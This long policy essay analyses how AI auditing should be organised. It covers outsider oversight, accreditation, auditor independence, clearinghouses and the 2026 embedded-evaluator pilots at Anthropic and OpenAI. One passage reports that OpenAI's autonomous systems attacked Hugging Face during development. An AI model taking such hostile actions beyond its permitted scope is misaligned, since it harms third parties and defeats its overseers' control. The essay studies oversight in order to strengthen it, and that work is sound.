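Protecting outsiders' independence is a weak reason for having no official channel for their findings. Outsiders can report to an office and stay just as independent, as long as they remain free to publish elsewhere without its permission. A compulsory channel would make them less independent, because an authority could then delay or bury a finding.

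Requiring regulators to respond to outsiders' findings within a fixed time would not slow outsiders down or narrow what they investigate. The better objection to such a duty is that regulators have limited staff, and many weak reports could take them away from serious cases. A minimum standard of evidence would meet much of that objection, but it would favour outsiders who can afford large tests over those who have found a serious harm but can document only a few examples.

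## The outsider-oversight model of 2022

Somebody has to set a minimum standard of evidence and check that outsiders meet it. In 2022 Raji and colleagues proposed institutions that could do this, as part of a wider plan to support outsiders. Lawmakers were starting to require audits of AI systems, but mostly expected companies to conduct or commission them. Raji and colleagues feared that such audits would resemble corporate environmental and social certification, whose standards can be so vague that a certificate proves little.

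### The argument and its weak points

The argument starts from conflicts of interest. A company that audits itself, or hires someone to do it, may lose money if the auditor finds a fault. Pymetrics, which sells hiring software, helped to frame the questions in its "cooperative audit". But internal auditors have better access. In the survey for *Who Audits the Auditors?*, none of them reported lacking data or technical details, whereas half of the independent auditors did. Companies also sometimes act on internal findings. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm in 2018 after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Raji and colleagues accept that internal audits are useful but argue against relying on them alone. The Amazon case doesn't refute that, because the public seldom learns what an internal audit found or whether the company acted on it.

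Internal audits also tend to neglect people who are not customers. A company that makes police software wants to satisfy police forces, while residents of the areas they patrol may have different concerns. Even if the company consults residents, as some proposals for impact assessments recommend, it still chooses whom to consult and how to interpret their answers. Outsiders don't automatically do better. Among auditors of all kinds in the same survey, 41 percent called it critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, but only two of the 46 who answered supplied a document showing that they had.

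Raji and colleagues say regulators lack the capacity to look after these people instead. One American bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, proposed 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission for this reason. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of British regulators, points out that many regulators already have powers to audit algorithms, and that some of its members have done so in cases that led to enforcement. Those cases are good evidence that regulators can audit, but they don't show how many systems regulators have the staff to examine. Using outsiders would also give regulators more work before it saved them any, because somebody would have to vet the outsiders, arrange their access and act on their results.

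The harms outsiders have exposed are the most persuasive part of the argument. Raji and colleagues list examples from hiring, tenant screening, child welfare, immigration and other fields. They don't count false alarms or investigations that found nothing, so the list can't show how often outsiders are right. But the argument depends only on outsiders having found some serious harms that companies and regulators had missed or tolerated, and Facebook's housing advertisements are a clear example.

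Outsiders made these discoveries with little special access or legal protection, but other investigations may need more of both. *Gender Shades* was possible because anybody could use the software it tested, and ProPublica could study COMPAS only because Florida has a strong records law. Companies have also sent outsiders legal threats and subpoenas. Even a sound finding may have little influence. New York's jails kept McKinsey's algorithm for more than two years after ProPublica's report.

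Raji and colleagues conclude that new institutions should give outsiders what they lack. This is the weakest step in their argument, because institutions can change the people they are meant to help. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) argues that established audit firms, standards bodies and venture capital are already shaping the field. Accounting firms could meet accreditation rules more easily than local newspapers and might end up with most of the privileges. Raji and colleagues reply that the result depends on how the institutions are designed, which is why most of their paper is about audits in other industries.

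### Five design features

The paper compares 13 American audit systems on five features. The table shows how three of the systems combine these features. Nursing homes must pass inspections to take part in Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes.

| Feature | Organic labels | Financial statements | Nursing homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and scope: who is audited, and against what | Every producer that wants the label, against a federal standard | Every public company, on its accounts and financial controls | Every home in the two programmes, on health and care |
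| Independence: who chooses and pays the auditor | The producer | The company, but the lead audit partner must rotate | The regulator |
| Privileges: what the auditor may see | The site | The site, accounts and governance documents | The site, clinical records, surveys and interviews |
| Professional standards: who may audit | Accredited private certifiers | Accredited private firms | Public inspectors, with no separate accreditation |
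| Action afterwards | Recommendations | Recommendations | Recommendations and publication |

A farmer who wants the organic label chooses and pays the certifier, who therefore has a reason to be lenient. Accreditation is the main safeguard. Financial auditing has the same weakness and also requires rotation, so that one partner does not grow too close to a client. Nursing home inspectors work for the state, so the home can't replace a strict inspector with a more lenient one. In the survey, all six third-party systems in which the auditee picks the auditor require accreditation, and none of the other seven systems does. Governments therefore seem to require accreditation when they don't control the auditor directly.

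Only two of the 13 systems require rotation, and only four require publication. The survey's four do not include financial audits, although Raji and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that anyone can look up listed companies' audit reports in an official database. All 13 systems give auditors some confidential information, which outsiders who study AI rarely get. Raji and colleagues consider this lack of access the greatest weakness of AI auditing.

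However, none of the 13 systems relies on outsiders. The auditee selects the auditor in nine of them, and a regulator does in the other four. The survey therefore offers possible ways to make contracted auditors and public inspectors more reliable, but it includes no official system built around reporters or campaigners whom nobody hired. Applying the same safeguards to them is guesswork, though reasonable for features such as access.

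### The proposed institutions

Raji had presented an earlier version of the plan at a Stanford conference in 2021. According to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), it included an incident reporting system, an oversight board and access to data through a regulator. Raji suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could run much of it, because the commission could already obtain company data and might share it with qualified auditors. The 2022 paper adds a register of results and leaves open whether the institutions should come from legislation, regulation or the industry itself. It describes four:

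- **A national incident reporting system** would take complaints about algorithms from the public. Regulators could see which systems attracted repeated complaints, then use contracts or bounties to encourage outsiders to audit them.
- **An audit oversight board** would set standards for audits and monitor the people who carry them out. It could require rotation, discipline auditors and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit.
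- **Mediated access** would let accredited auditors, including journalists, law firms and public-interest groups, use protected data or models under conditions set by a third body.
- **A register of audit results** would hold a report of every audit, with summaries open to the public or to approved readers.

Suppose many tenants complain that a screening program unfairly rejects black applicants. The incident system would collect the complaints, and a regulator could invite a newspaper to investigate. Once the board had accredited the newspaper, its reporters could analyse the program's past decisions and check them against the Fair Housing Act. Their report would go into the register, where the housing department could find it and the company could not suppress it, but the proposal does not require the department to respond.

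The board's model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. The PCAOB sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and disciplines those who break the rules. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that its inspections improved audits by driving weaker auditors out of the market.

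Recent events show how vulnerable such a board can be. Bramwell's *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate’s Nonpartisan Referee* recounts that in 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have cut off the board's fees and given its duties to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The board survived, but it reduced its 2026 budget to $362.1 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025). Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* reports that the SEC has also removed four of the board's five members. A board for AI auditors would face similar risks and might have fewer defenders than the PCAOB, which oversees the audits that investors rely on.

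Federal AI policy differs from the 2022 plan. The Hoover Institution describes an executive order of June 2026 that set up a voluntary scheme for leading AI companies to share models with federal evaluators. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The scheme gives access to government staff, while Raji and colleagues wanted outsiders to have access as well.

### What an audit should ask

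Vague questions produce results that nobody can compare. Raji and colleagues cite Eccles and colleagues (2012), who studied what companies told investors about climate change. Although the SEC had issued guidance, some companies disclosed nothing, others used stock phrases and a few gave detailed figures for emissions and energy use. Eccles and colleagues recommended separate standards for each industry. Financial auditors narrow their task by focusing on items material to investors.

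Raji and colleagues suggest that AI auditors start from existing law. The question "Is there bias?" has no single answer, as the COMPAS dispute showed. An auditor can get further by asking whether an advertising platform breaks a particular rule in the Fair Housing Act, and a court can use the answer.

However, a narrow question can hide other faults. Raji and colleagues report criticism of Twitter, Facebook and HireVue for concentrating on fairness while neglecting privacy, misinformation or whether a product works at all. They propose letting many outsiders ask different precise questions about the same system, which should catch more faults than a single official checklist would, provided that auditors don't all choose the same fashionable problem. Starting from existing law also does little about harms that no law yet covers.

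People who work on AI audits disagree about how tightly the law should define an audit. In the survey for *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 47 percent wanted regulation to define explicitly what an audit involves, and 53 percent preferred standards and guidelines. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the audit firm ORCAA, feared that a legal definition would be too narrow, while Liz O'Sullivan, then head of another AI audit firm, worried that a law requiring "audits" without defining them would attract dishonest businesses.

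### Inspectors who disagreed

Even when auditors agree on the question, they may answer it differently. Ho (2017), in *Does Peer Review Work?*, tested this with restaurant inspectors in King County, Washington. Ho, who later co-wrote the 2022 paper, randomly assigned half of the inspectors to peer review. According to Stanford Law School, they spent one day a week for 16 weeks with a randomly chosen colleague. They took turns leading the inspection, scored violations separately and then discussed their differences.

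The paired inspectors saw identical conditions but disagreed 60 percent of the time. They differed over how serious a risk was and how the health code applied. The department used these disagreements to decide which parts of the code needed clearer guidance and more training.

Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that the two groups had carried out independently. Peer review raised the number of violations recorded by 17 to 19 percent and appeared to make inspectors more consistent. Random assignment makes it likely that the programme caused the change. A higher count doesn't prove greater accuracy, because inspectors could have become stricter about doubtful cases, but consistent inspections are at least fairer to restaurants. The county made peer review standard practice.

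The inspectors all used the same health code, but AI auditors have nothing comparable. Only 7 percent of those surveyed for *Who Audits the Auditors?* said they used a standard framework and set of tools. Two AI auditors might therefore disagree even more often than two inspectors, and regulators could test this by having two auditors assess the same system.

Stricter rules can help up to a point. Carcello and colleagues, whom Raji and colleagues cite, found that more rule-based standards in Belgium reduced errors in financial audits and made auditors more independent. Gao and Zhang, whom they also cite, warn that very detailed standards can encourage auditors to tick boxes instead of using their judgement. Box-ticking would be a particular problem in AI, where products change faster than a standards body can revise its standards.

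Raji and colleagues say that research strongly supports training, standards and accreditation. Their evidence for the first two is good, but for accreditation they show mainly that it is common, and cite no study that measures its effect. Their closest evidence is on government licences, which had no clear effect on the quality of accountants or dentists and mixed results for teachers. They prefer accreditation to licensing partly because licensing reduces the number of people who can do a job, but strict accreditation could do that too.

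### What happened when cities published grades

Publishing an audit can put pressure on the company and lets other people check the auditor's work. The best-known evidence comes from restaurants, where officials post inspection grades at the door for customers to see. Jin and Leslie (2003) compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999 and reported that the city's grades had reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20 percent. Their result persuaded many other places to adopt grades. *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure* later challenged it with more than five times as much hospital data, from 1983 to 2009.

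Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, had already found serious problems with restaurant grading elsewhere. The study covered more than 700,000 inspections in ten places and concentrated on San Diego and New York. In San Diego nearly every restaurant got an A, so customers learned almost nothing from the grade. In New York a good score did not meaningfully predict how clean a restaurant would be later, and letter grades had no discernible effect on food poisoning. Inspectors also spent time settling disputes over grades, which took them away from more dangerous restaurants.

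Other studies are more favourable. *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* found that restaurants got better inspection scores and paid less in fines after a grading policy began, with no clear change in sales. The scores may have improved because kitchens were cleaner or, given Ho's findings, because inspectors were more generous.

*Digitizing Disclosure* studied how customers responded when the review site Yelp posted San Francisco's restaurant hygiene scores. Their intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent compared with other restaurants. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to get another. The city already had the scores, but customers needed to see them while choosing where to eat.

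These studies suggest that published results can change behaviour if the inspections are reliable and the right people see the results in time. King County tried to ensure reliability when it introduced grades in 2017. *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure* (2021) describes how the grading system's designers drew on several inspections and another peer review trial, so that a grade would depend less on any one visit or inspector.

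An AI audit register would have to meet the same conditions, and customer pressure would often be weaker. Someone choosing a chatbot might avoid one with a poor report, but a welfare claimant can't choose which algorithm the city uses. For public systems, the readers who matter are officials, judges and legislators, who would probably find the full method and data more useful than simple grades.

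Disclosure also costs money. Raji and colleagues cite an estimate that companies spent an average of $2.2 million each to comply with financial reporting rules introduced after Enron. To limit the cost and protect trade secrets, they recommend publishing summaries and reserving full reports for people with a good reason to see them. The accounting board has a different compromise, keeping some of the faults it finds in audit firms secret if the firms correct them within 12 months. A similar rule for AI could encourage quick repairs, but people already harmed by a system would not learn why.

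### Limits, and the case for public auditors

Raji and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is selective, because it comes from so many fields, and that they mainly consider the United States. Hartmann and colleagues have since argued that audits by researchers and civil society are also vital in the European Union. The 2022 paper mixes public inspections with private audits, on the grounds that both check for the same faults. It also assesses each design feature separately and has no evidence on all of them combined, although the features may depend on one another. For example, better access may achieve little if the company can still choose a friendly auditor.

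Three of the four authors returned to the subject with a larger group in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024). They warn that a rule may fail to address the harm it targets or may conflict with other aims, as when privacy requirements make it harder to test for bias. They describe auditing as effective but expensive, and say agreed criteria are hard to find. They still supported the main idea. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a summary of their work, recommends incident reporting and third-party audits under government oversight, because these would inform the government without drastically increasing its own capacity.

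In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues make a stronger case for building that capacity. They compared auditing in nine industries, including aircraft certification, cyber security at nuclear plants, medical software, radio devices and companies' annual reports. They rated how critical each industry's risks were, using measures such as possible harm to other people, the difficulty of checking safety and the sensitivity of the information. Public bodies generally did more of the auditing where the risks were critical and a few large firms dominated the market. Private auditors did most of the auditing of radio devices and annual reports, where there is far more to check and mistakes are less dangerous.

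Stein and colleagues derived a three-step test from these cases. A policymaker first asks whether an audit is critical enough to need an auditor independent of the company, then finds out who has, or could efficiently build, the necessary staff, skills and access, and finally picks the kind of auditor that best fits both answers. For the most advanced AI, Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies or their appointed experts should run tests that require access to a model's inner workings and concern dangers such as biological weapons. Private auditors under public oversight could review a company's management and run standard tests that need only black-box access.

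They estimate that a public body in the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff for this, many of them technical specialists. They call the figure a rough approximation. It assumes that the American generative AI industry is worth $25 billion, as it was in 2024. The comparison shows who audits in each industry but doesn't measure how well the audits work. Nine cases are also too few to separate the effect of risk from that of political history.

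Stein and colleagues consider only audits that regulation requires, so they do not list academic or civil society auditors separately, though they say the category of publicly appointed auditors could include them. Official auditors and the outsiders of the 2022 model could divide the work. The results of a test for weapons knowledge may be too dangerous to publish, so it makes sense for a government laboratory to run it. Outsiders are useful for finding harms that nobody has yet thought to test for. Hera Rizwan found that a face recognition app in India failed to recognise some pregnant women, a problem that an official test programme would probably not have looked for.

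### Does accreditation protect journalists or license them?

Raji and colleagues object to proposals that reserve access for academics, who have to pursue questions novel enough to publish in a journal. If journalists were accredited too, they could examine data they can't get through records requests. Professional standards could also set out when an accredited auditor is immune from legal action.

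Under the proposal, auditors could lose their accreditation for selling a company's information to competitors, for poor data security or for using the data for anything other than the audit. Few reporters would object to the first two rules, but the third is better suited to accounting than to journalism. If a reporter auditing a hiring tool for racial bias discovered that it also secretly scored applicants' health, the newspaper could lose its accreditation for publishing the discovery, even though the public would have good reason to want to know.

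Raji and colleagues distinguish accreditation, which usually comes from a non-governmental body, from licensing by the state. Their plan blurs the distinction, because the board that vets auditors could be part of a public agency. The removal of four members of the accounting board shows how quickly officials can replace the people in charge. A government that disliked a newspaper's reporting could appoint board members likely to find fault with the newspaper's audits.

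People in the field are wary of accreditation as well. *Who Audits the Auditors?* surveyed 152 people, who ranked 13 possible regulatory measures. Laws requiring audits came first, notifying people judged by an algorithm came second, and incident reporting came third. Accreditation was among the three least popular measures, and 75 people put it last. A central body to oversee AI systems was also in the bottom three, and 73 percent preferred several agencies that each knew their own industry. These results apply only partly to the 2022 model, because its board would oversee auditors, not AI systems. They also reflect few outsiders' views, since only 11 respondents had worked as third-party auditors. Most respondents were in the United States.

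Raji was an author of both 2022 papers, but the survey paper is more cautious about accreditation. It recommends considering accreditation but warns that it could become a rubber stamp or shut out journalists, independent researchers and community groups. It also gives the case for some form of quality control, since many auditors worry that others in the field are not rigorous. Of 43 auditors asked for a link to their work, only seven gave any documentation and four gave results, often because confidentiality agreements kept them from sharing more. Publishing methods and results would let readers judge an auditor's quality without a credential. The auditors whom respondents most admired had all published at least one audit.

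Whether accreditation protects journalists therefore depends mainly on what they can still do without it. If unaccredited reporters can test public products, request records, receive leaks and publish, accreditation only adds access, and a newspaper that loses it is no worse off than before it was accredited. Accreditation becomes a licence in practice if regulators and courts ignore findings from anyone who lacks it, or if the law protects only accredited auditors. Under such rules, Northpointe could have dismissed ProPublica's study of COMPAS because of who did it, without addressing its figures.

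Some safeguards would reduce this risk. Legal protection could depend on how researchers behave, not on who employs them. The board could approve individual requests for data instead of deciding who counts as an auditor, and researchers could appeal refusals to a court. The board should also have no power to read reports before publication, a condition Raji and colleagues already criticise when companies impose it. Some newspapers would still refuse conditions from a public body, but under these rules they would lose only the extra access.

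## Independence: who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with every accreditation may still owe its next contract to the company it examines. Four separate tests show how far that dependence goes:

- who selects the auditor, and can replace it
- who pays, and can stop paying
- who sets the questions
- who controls what the auditor publishes

An auditor can pass some of these tests and fail others. A company may pay an auditor in full and still leave them free to publish everything, or it may have the right to delete evidence from an unpaid auditor's report.

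### Polluting factories in Gujarat

The best evidence on selection and payment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories were required to have environmental audits but chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year randomised trial there with 473 plants. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did.

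The researchers randomly assigned auditors to plants in the treated group, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants.

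Raji and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that auditors are more accurate when they are paid from a common pool. But the trial changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked all at once, so it can't isolate the effect of payment.

A calculation shows why the changes might reinforce one another. Let V be the value of an auditor's future work for a client and q the extra chance of losing it by reporting a fault. Let r be the chance that somebody discovers a false report and D the damage to the auditor if they do. A purely self-interested auditor hides the fault when qV > rD. If the future work is worth $1 million and reporting the fault adds a 50 percent chance of losing it, the expected cost of reporting is $500,000. If discovery would cost the auditor $4 million and has a 5 percent chance, the expected cost of hiding the fault is $200,000, so the auditor hides it. Random assignment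 and pooled fees bring q close to zero, and repeat measurements raise r.

The first of these changes would be easier to apply to AI than the second. A second engineer can check a chimney reading by measuring again, but two competent, honest evaluators may disagree about how dangerous a model is. Repeat checks would work better for narrow measurements, such as how often a hiring tool rejects matched applicants. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to shuffle among them, whereas only a few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models. The design is therefore better suited to routine audits of common products than to investigations inside a leading AI company.

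### Lenient garages and familiar inspectors

Car owners who can choose their own inspector tend to choose a lenient one, according to research that Raji and colleagues review. Owners were also significantly less likely to return to an emissions testing station that had given them a bad result. Companies that make hiring software are in much the same position when they shop for a routine bias audit. A leading AI developer has fewer auditors to choose from, but each of those auditors has very few clients, so losing a client would hurt the auditor more.

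Auditors face more pressure when they also sell the auditee other services. Emissions-testing stations with more opportunities to sell a customer something else were more likely to pass cars that failed to meet the standards. Consultants who also sold a company other services recommended higher salaries for its chief executive. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned consulting fees as well as audit fees from Enron, whose accounts overstated profits by $1.5 billion. However, one study found that such sales did not affect the quality of expert reports written for companies facing a takeover. The risk applies to consultancies that both evaluate AI and help clients install it, though nobody has measured how large it is for them.

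Familiarity can make auditors lenient even without money at stake. An analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers found that monitors went easier on factories they had inspected before. The evidence for mandatory rotation as a remedy is mixed. One study of financial auditors found few benefits overall, although companies corrected their past accounts more often in the two years after a new lead partner arrived, which suggests that the new partners caught some mistakes. A new auditor also has to learn the client's business from scratch. This probably takes a lot of work in AI, since Raji and colleagues note that merely understanding the data behind housing advertisements on a large platform could take a long time. Using two evaluators with overlapping terms might keep some of the expertise while limiting the familiarity.

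### HireVue and Pymetrics

HireVue chose and hired ORCAA to audit its hiring software. It also controlled the scope and released the results through its own public relations channels. Readers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the report. The audit therefore fails all four tests, and the last failure is the most damaging because readers who might have detected the effects of the others could not freely discuss the report.

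Raji and colleagues also criticise the "cooperative audit" of Pymetrics. It falls short on the third test because the company helped frame the questions, although the auditors had proposed the arrangement. Cooperation has some value, since the people who built a system know where its data came from and can correct a misunderstanding before it spoils the results. But a company that helps choose the questions can steer an honest auditor away from a fault without changing any answers. The auditor could reduce that risk by listing the questions the company suggested, removed or refused.

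### Evaluators inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company, with access like that of its staff, but belongs to another organisation. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both offered to admit such evaluators (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*, 2026). Altman's offer followed revelations that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Because these evaluators work under an agreement with the company, they are contracted auditors for that work, not outsiders.

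The companies base their case on information the public can't see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that publishing some safety information would help malicious users or competitors, so the company shows it to evaluators, who publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that evaluators inside the company can observe a model during training, question employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

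Evaluators make a similar argument. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers have often received a model only shortly before its release. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself. Its point about timing still holds, because outsiders cannot test a model that only the company's staff can use.

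On 18 September, a coalition of evaluation groups replied to the offers with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its more than 100 signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Joy Buolamwini of *Gender Shades* and Daniel Ho, a co-author of the outsider-oversight model. They set five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent of the company, keep editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. The company doesn't own or govern them, has no other significant business with them and never makes a reward depend on their findings.
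- Each company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them report disagreements.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company may redact only for a limited time and to protect critical interests, such as security or privacy.
- Evaluators are safe from retaliation, including lawsuits, and their funding continues if their findings are unflattering.
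- Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties.

The conditions cover payment and publication well. They are weaker on selection because companies would still choose whom to admit, although having several evaluators makes it harder for a company to rely on a single friendly one. The signatories also say that embedding should complement broader access for independent researchers, not replace it.

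Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving employee-like access to staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the six evaluators could publish their conclusions without a company veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stressed that Anthropic could still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. A week after the announcement, Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asked whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

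METR's next report on the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which nobody could measure from the public product. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Publishing conclusions and publishing evidence are therefore separate tests. Without most of the key evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgement in a way that readers of ProPublica's COMPAS data did not.

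Under an agreement between Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for evaluation. Accenture also helps businesses and governments use AI, so it has useful knowledge but also a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, a leading supplier. Whether Accenture meets the letter's first condition depends on how much other business the two companies do together. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

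### OpenAI's four assessors

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which evaluate models, and Goodfire, which specialises in analysing their inner workings. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce sets out its terms in unusual detail and admits that its access is not "employee-like". The table compares these terms with those of HireVue's audit and a newspaper investigation.

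| Test | ORCAA at HireVue | Transluce at OpenAI | A newspaper acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | HireVue | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | The newspaper |
| Who pays? | HireVue | Not OpenAI, though it covers computing, equipment and workspace | The newspaper and its funders |
| Who sets the questions? | HireVue controls the scope | Transluce, within the access OpenAI grants | The newspaper |
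| Who controls publication? | HireVue | Transluce, but OpenAI can request redactions and nothing may appear about internal-only models | The newspaper |

Transluce does much better than ORCAA on payment and publication. It will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused and give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious gap, because access to those models is one of the main arguments for embedding. The committee can read the results, but the public would have to rely on the committee to act on them.

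Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI from office gossip, but it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can publish damaging information from employees.

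Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than auditing, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is a good sign, but a company that might buy its evaluator can influence it without paying it anything.

Critics told NPR that the pilot fell far short of Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Short pilots are a sensible way to work out security and procedure, but they also mean that evaluators can return only if invited. Another invitation is the kind of future benefit that V measures in the calculation above.

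Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, can't prevent the hope of future access from shaping a current evaluation. He adds that it misses pending job offers and lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator might accept no fee and still hope for a job, a second invitation or another grant from an investor in the company. Longer agreements that the company can't cancel over an unwelcome finding would reduce the pressure to secure a second invitation. Cooling-off periods could help with job offers, and disclosure by donors could help with grants.

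Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traces ties between the forum's 12 members, the AI industry and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on AI safety. For example, the head of Guidelight, one of the members, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Such ties mean that several members might share the same blind spots, which weakens the protection of having more than one evaluator. They don't show that any evaluation was wrong, and people who have worked at AI companies often know best where to look for problems.

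### A few specialists or many outsiders

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fullest plan for auditing by specialists. Private auditors, commercial and non-profit, would use confidential information to verify leading AI companies' safety and security claims. They would examine each company as a whole, including its internal use of models and its managers' decisions, and choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's.

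The plan grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Level 2 gives auditors more confidential information and a wider view of the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so even a specialist with deep access can't be sure the company has shown everything.

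To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the accounting board created after Enron, could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also call for urgent work on ways to make auditors less financially dependent on the companies they audit, and discuss the risks of being paid by those companies, and the alternatives, in an appendix. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they know the practical difficulties but would also benefit from more demand for audits.

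Under the outsider model proposed in 2022, auditors have shallower access, but more people can examine the system and ask more questions. The proposal also called for better access. Suppose, for illustration, that a specialist inside the company has an 80 percent chance of finding a certain fault and an outsider using the public product has a 10 percent chance. If ten outsiders work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. With sixteen, it rises to about 81 percent, slightly higher than the specialist's chance.

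If the specialist's dependence on the company keeps half of such findings from the public, the specialist's chance of exposing the fault falls to 40 percent, and five outsiders together would match it. But additional outsiders help little if they all run the same test, and no number of them can find a fault that appears only in an unreleased model.

The two designs are therefore suited to finding different faults. Specialists are better placed to find weak security, dangerous behaviour during training and unsafe internal decisions. Outsiders can examine how a released product treats the very different people who use it, and can check a specialist's public claims about a released model. The main danger in combining the designs is that a company will use its embedded evaluators as a reason to refuse everyone else, which is why the letter's call for broader access matters.

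### A clearinghouse to assign auditors

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a September 2026 Federation of American Scientists memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes that AI companies no longer choose their own assessors. It criticizes AI safety claims for relying entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they have picked. That fairly describes most work that needs confidential access, but it overlooks outsiders' tests of public products.

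Under the proposal, the federal government would create a clearinghouse with three tasks:

- Accreditation: it would set minimum standards for private auditors and decide who met them.
- Assignment: it would match auditors to audits as a neutral intermediary, so that a company could not pick its own.
- Payment: it would collect fees from AI companies that opted in, and use the money to support the auditors.

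The clearinghouse proposal is the closest to the Gujarat design, because a company would help fund audits without choosing or directly paying its auditor. It would do well on the first two tests, but a neutrally assigned auditor would still need the right to set questions and publish findings. The clearinghouse would also need people to repeat some audits, since the Gujarat result may have depended partly on such checks.

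The main weakness is that the fee is optional. A company that expects a bad result can stay out, and one that pays a large share of the fees can threaten to leave. Tying membership to something companies want, such as government contracts, would discourage them from leaving. Assigning auditors may also do little for independence if only two or three have the necessary skills, although steady funding could help new ones start.

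A federal body would be open to political pressure too. Garcia and Siegel Singh themselves argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. They see this as a reason to have agencies oversee private auditors instead of evaluating models directly, but a government that controlled the clearinghouse could still influence who got accredited. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund run by an independent non-profit, with advice from industry and civil society. Such a fund would be less exposed to political pressure but would have less power to make companies take part.

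### Who pays the outsiders

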